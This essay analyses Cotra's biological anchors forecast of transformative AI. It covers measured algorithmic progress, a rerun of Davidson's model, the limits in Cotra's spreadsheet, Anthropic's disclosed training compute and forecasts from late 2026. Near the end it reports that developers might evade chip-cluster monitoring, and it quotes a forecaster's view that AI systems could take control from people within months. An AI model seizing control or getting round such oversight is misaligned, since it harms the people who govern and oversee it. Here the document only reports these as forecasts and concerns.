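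Alexander also uses 3.6 for the measured growth in computation alone, before any gain from algorithms (3.6 × 3.0 gives roughly his 10.7). He may have repeated the number by mistake, or it could be an average. Cotra's inputs have affordable compute growing more than fivefold a year from AlphaStar to 2025, and averaging that faster growth with the slower years up to about 2033 gives 3.6 when algorithms are included.

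The choice affects how much of the gap is attributed to algorithmic efficiency. Measured growth is four times faster each year than the 2.6 figure, and algorithmic efficiency accounts for only a little over half of that difference in orders of magnitude. The rest comes from spending on computation, whose growth slows sharply in 2025 in the spreadsheet. Developers may not keep up the measured pace, since spending that grows 2.6-fold a year from $1 billion reaches 1% of American GDP in about 2031.

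### Why Cotra's algorithmic estimate was low

Cotra relied mainly on the OpenAI study of image classifiers, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. They estimated that rate by fitting a curve to only six models, which they retrained themselves. Cotra assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two to three and a half years, and warned that she had studied this part of her model least.

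A halving every 16 months is a gain of 1.7 times a year, so using that rate unchanged would still have left her well short of threefold. Even the fastest rate in her other source, a halving every 13 months, is a gain of only 1.9 times a year. The slowdown she added by judgment accounts for between a quarter and a third of her error, measured in orders of magnitude, and the rest came from the evidence she used.

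Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already found most of the improvements, while many remain to be found at the frontier. He cites later research in which the apparent speed of progress varied by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task.

The size of the training run may matter too. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes innovations that help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a design called mixture of experts improves efficiency by 10% at one size and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. AlexNet was tiny by current standards, so a test that measures only the computation needed to match it will miss most of such a gain. This also gives some support to Cotra's choice, made for another reason,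 to let requirements fall faster for the anchors that need more computation.

### What Crox's rerun changed

Alexander concluded that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast "very close" to current expectations, because Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. Crox did get about 2030, but he changed two things, not just algorithmic progress.

Davidson's model estimates what share of economic tasks AI can automate at each level of effective compute. Unlike Cotra's spreadsheet, it includes feedback loops in which AI that automates research speeds up further progress. Its requirement for full automation was 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Crox thought this far too high, given what AI could already do. He guessed that systems from late 2024, which he put at about 1e27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had estimated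 that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so Crox arrived at a requirement of 2e32 FLOP.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox then assumed slower growth in computation and algorithms after 2025, to allow for financial and other limits. His scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030. Using the measured growth rates, which include spending as well as algorithms, brings the date forward by five or six years, while lowering the requirement brings it forward by eight. The requirement was the part of the model that came mostly from Cotra's anchors, and Crox's replacement rests on a guess about automation that he called hard to ground in data.

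### The limits in Cotra's spreadsheet

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Cotra's files with the rates measured up to 2025. Hadshar's 2023 copy comes closest, but she lacked most of that data. The simple formulas can stand in for a rerun, and they show that the row for the maximum improvement is an obstacle, one that Davidson's model doesn't have in the same form.

The short horizon anchor's median requirement becomes affordable in late 2036 if algorithmic progress halves it every three years. Algorithmic progress can reduce the requirement by at most 2 orders of magnitude. If the requirement halves every year instead, it reaches that limit in under seven years, cheaper hardware and larger budgets have to close the rest of the gap, and it becomes affordable in late 2033. At the measured rate, a threefold fall each year, it reaches the limit in just over four years, but the date is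 still late 2033. The date would be no earlier even if the full reduction came on the first day of 2025.

The rate matters even less for the anchors that require more compute. At threefold a year, the medium horizon crossing moves by less than a year from 2044, because Cotra's slower rate also reaches nearly all the permitted improvement by then. The long horizon and evolution crossings do not move.

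The next table adds one correction at a time. The overall medians use the same bell-curve approximation as the breakdown of Hobbhahn's changes and could be off by a couple of years.

| Inputs, each row added to those above | Short horizon crossing | Overall median |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | Late 2036 | 2052 |
| Requirements fall threefold a year | Late 2033 | About 2051 |
| No maximum improvement | Late 2030 | About 2037 |
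| Algorithmic progress counted from 2020 | Late 2027 | About 2034 |
| Computation per run grows 3.6-fold a year | Late 2026 | About 2032 |

Alexander's claim is therefore false for the spreadsheet as Cotra published it. Entering the right rate in 2020 and changing nothing else would still have produced a forecast in the early 2050s. The claim is roughly true if "algorithmic progress" covers the rate, the limit and the missing years from 2020 to 2025, because correcting all three accounts for about 18 of the 20 years between the first row and the last.

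The limit also looks like the row that the data contradict most clearly. Cotra's report describes the 2 orders of magnitude as the room for improvement between 2020 and 2100, but threefold progress a year adds up to 2.4 orders of magnitude in the first five years. This doesn't quite refute her, because she was forecasting the computation needed for a transformative model and expected gains on other tasks to carry over only partly. Even so, measured progress passed her limit for the whole century by 2025, so the limit needs a much stronger defence than she gave it.

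Alexander remarked that the strange anchors hardly matter, because the highest and lowest cancel out and leave something like the medium horizon anchor. But putting all the weight on that anchor brings the median forward from 2052 to 2044, or to about 2048 if the user keeps the 10% chance that nothing is enough. That is a larger change than tripling efficiency every year under the original limits. His claim holds up better once the limits are removed, because the short and long horizon crossings are then about nine years apart instead of 25, and a mistake about horizon length shifts the date much less.

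### How fast algorithms have really improved

The usual estimate is threefold, but researchers disagree about the rate and what it measures. Epoch AI defines software progress as the fall in the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. This includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms, so "algorithmic progress" is a slightly misleading name.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which covered 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote, estimates efficiency gains of about sixfold a year by comparing how much computation models of different dates needed to reach the same score on a common scale. The study built this scale from many benchmarks, linking them through models tested on more than one, because most benchmarks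 become useless within a few years, once models score near the maximum.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less computation than any earlier model, and finds that the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year. Critics replied that the result depends on a few models, notably Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of computation. Later models could beat them with less computation and without much new insight, and leaving them out should give something close to the earlier estimates.

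The slower rate of progress is the right one for the spreadsheet, because the requirements row concerns an achievement that no developer has reached. Catch-up progress measures how quickly the compute needed to repeat a known achievement falls. Cotra had already argued that researchers can't directly reduce the compute a task needs until somebody has done it once.

There are also doubts about extrapolating any of these rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes much of the measured gains to the Transformer, which replaced an older type of neural network in 2017 and 2018 and helps more as models grow, and to the Chinchilla correction of 2022. The Transformer came before Cotra's report, so "2020 methods" already included it and it cannot lower her requirement again. The Chinchilla correction reduced the compute needed for a given result, but in her notebook it raises the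 data needed for a brain-sized model. If this account is right, threefold overstates how much her requirement has fallen since 2020, at least until the period covered by the newer estimates.

### Does the requirement belong to 2020?

Another difficulty is that the "2020" requirement is barely tied to 2020, as David Schneider-Joseph pointed out in the comments on Alexander's review. To decide how much worse than the brain an artificial design would be, Cotra used comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These contain almost no information about the state of machine learning in 2020, so someone making the same comparisons in 2000 or 2040 would get nearly the same number. Alexander found the point interesting enough to repeat in *Open Thread 422*, where he asked whether everyone had missed it.

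Shah's proposal to repeat the comparison with the technology of 1950 and 2000 would have exposed this, because machine learning methods changed greatly over those decades while kidneys stayed the same. The date matters because the spreadsheet subtracts algorithmic progress from a particular year onward. If the true date for the requirement is 20 years earlier or later, the requirement is off by 3 orders of magnitude at Cotra's halving time of two years. She gave the comparison an uncertainty of only one order of magnitude either way. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the error is 9.5 orders of magnitude, which is more than the distance between the short and long horizon anchors. Faster progress therefore makes the anchors less reliable as well as bringing the forecast dates forward.

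Cotra took two parts of the method, the ratio of computation to parameters and the ratio of parameters to data, from networks that researchers had trained by 2020. These ratios describe how a network of a given size behaves, but Cotra estimated the size itself from the brain and the comparison with nature.

### The case against a half-defence

Alexander concluded that Cotra had got nearly everything right except one parameter. A critic on LessWrong replied the same month that he had given the method too much credit.

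The critic's main argument is that multiplying rough guesses works only when each guess comes from some real understanding of the quantity. If each guess is off by a factor of two or so, some errors cancel and the answer can be quite good. The critic tried the method on the number of American car dealerships and missed by about a factor of ten. On this view, an anchor that consists mostly of the computation done by nematodes shows that the process producing the guesses was no longer based on such understanding. Averaging it with other anchors from the same process hides the problem without fixing it, even though two implausible extremes cancel out.

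This argument is persuasive about what the evolution anchor means, but it explains the mistake less well, because the anchor contributes only about 2 percentage points in 2052. Crox's rerun better supports the critic's broader point. To get a date near 2030, Crox had to lower the computation requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude, and he based the new requirement on what AI systems could do, not on biology. The critic made the same observation about Kokotajlo, who kept Cotra's framework but did the hard part, estimating the computation required, himself.

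They also disagreed about whether the paradigm had changed. Yudkowsky had expected new approaches to make any calculation based on steady trends obsolete. Alexander found no such break by early 2026, only a bend in the trend in 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering. He thought this too small to explain the error. The critic considered it exactly what Yudkowsky had meant, and noted that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had differed by a factor of a hundred. A commenter replied in Cotra's defense that extra computation at the time of use soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace larger training runs for long.

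In the spreadsheet, a method that gets more out of the same training run counts as a fall in the requirement. A user could have entered a fall as large as the one that happened, but only by overriding both the halving time and the limit, and nothing in the framework indicated that users should expect one so large.

Alexander treats the short horizon anchor as ruled out because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours, yet are still not transformative. Neither side pointed out that this evidence concerns METR's time horizon, not the delay before feedback that Cotra's horizon length measures. If anything, a model that learned from quick feedback and can now work for hours is evidence that training with short horizons can produce more capable models than she expected.

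One reader of Alexander's review suspected that Cotra had settled on a date before choosing her inputs, and that if she had found a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep her forecast respectable. Alexander answered that she had little choice about the rate, because the study she used was the only suitable one at the time, and that rounding its result up instead of down would still have given a date far too late. The reader then pointed out that her 2022 revision shortened her timelines through several changes other than a faster algorithmic rate. The limits she set on algorithmic improvement support the reader's reply, because they were her own judgments, with no study behind them, and affected her median more than the rate did. She could have reached a different date by changing them, but this doesn't show that she chose them to protect the date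 she published.

### Smaller training runs than the model allowed

In December 2026 Anthropic released evidence on the row for affordable compute. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities, though he still considered computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the amount.

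backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this total includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

Cotra's best guess is that a developer could afford a training run of 7.5e26 FLOP in 2026, over seven times that ceiling. A developer may choose not to train the largest model it can afford, and Anthropic has many other uses for its chips. Still, the frontier advanced faster than Cotra expected, even though these training runs were smaller than she thought possible.

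Her framework can express this by converting a modern run into the amount of computation that would have been equivalent with the methods of 2020:

1e26 × 3^6 = 7e28 FLOP at threefold progress a year

1e26 × 6^6 = 5e30 FLOP at sixfold progress a year

The first result is above the lifetime anchor's median of 1e28 and far below the short horizon median of 1e31. The second is half the short horizon median. If the sixfold estimate is right and carries over to transformative tasks, there is a nearly even chance under the model that existing training runs already satisfy the short horizon anchor. Under the published limit of 2 orders of magnitude, the same run counts as at most 1e28.

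backslashN worried that the low figure could undermine international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, since developers might soon be able to train dangerous models on smaller, unmonitored clusters.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Early in the year, Sarma and colleagues found that the central estimates for artificial general intelligence from computation-based models and prediction markets fell in the 2030s. A large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the previous survey's median. Cotra's original median is later than any of these, although definitions differ enough to shift a date by a decade or more.

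The more recent forecasts predict much earlier dates, mainly in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the investigation that persuaded Cotra that research was accelerating. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. Anthropic had most of the evidence that METR found most informative removed from the public version, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

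The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo now works, revised its dates within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Cotra's best guess gives an 8% probability that anyone can even afford to train a transformative model by 2030.

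The model described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) still shares its basic structure with the one in the biological anchors report. It sets how much effective compute a milestone requires and projects when developers will reach that amount. The requirement no longer comes from biology. The forecasters at first derived it from METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what length of task would correspond to fully automated programming. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

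Although direct measurements have replaced the anchors, the model's forecasts can still miss. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, the speedup the forecasters infer from METR's report. They could not settle on an explanation for the miss. Their simpler extrapolations, several of which leave out any further acceleration from automation, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

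The inference from METR's report is open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computation for their experiments, and that some of the acceleration comes from those purchases. In his formula, software progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and research computation to the power 0.45. By his calculation, AI explains less than half of the acceleration. Cotra's spreadsheet has no row for experimental computation, only for the final training run, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two explanations.

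Forecasters outside the project have also changed their timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, whose comparisons with nature helped set the size of Cotra's transformative model, thinks AI systems could take control from people within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.
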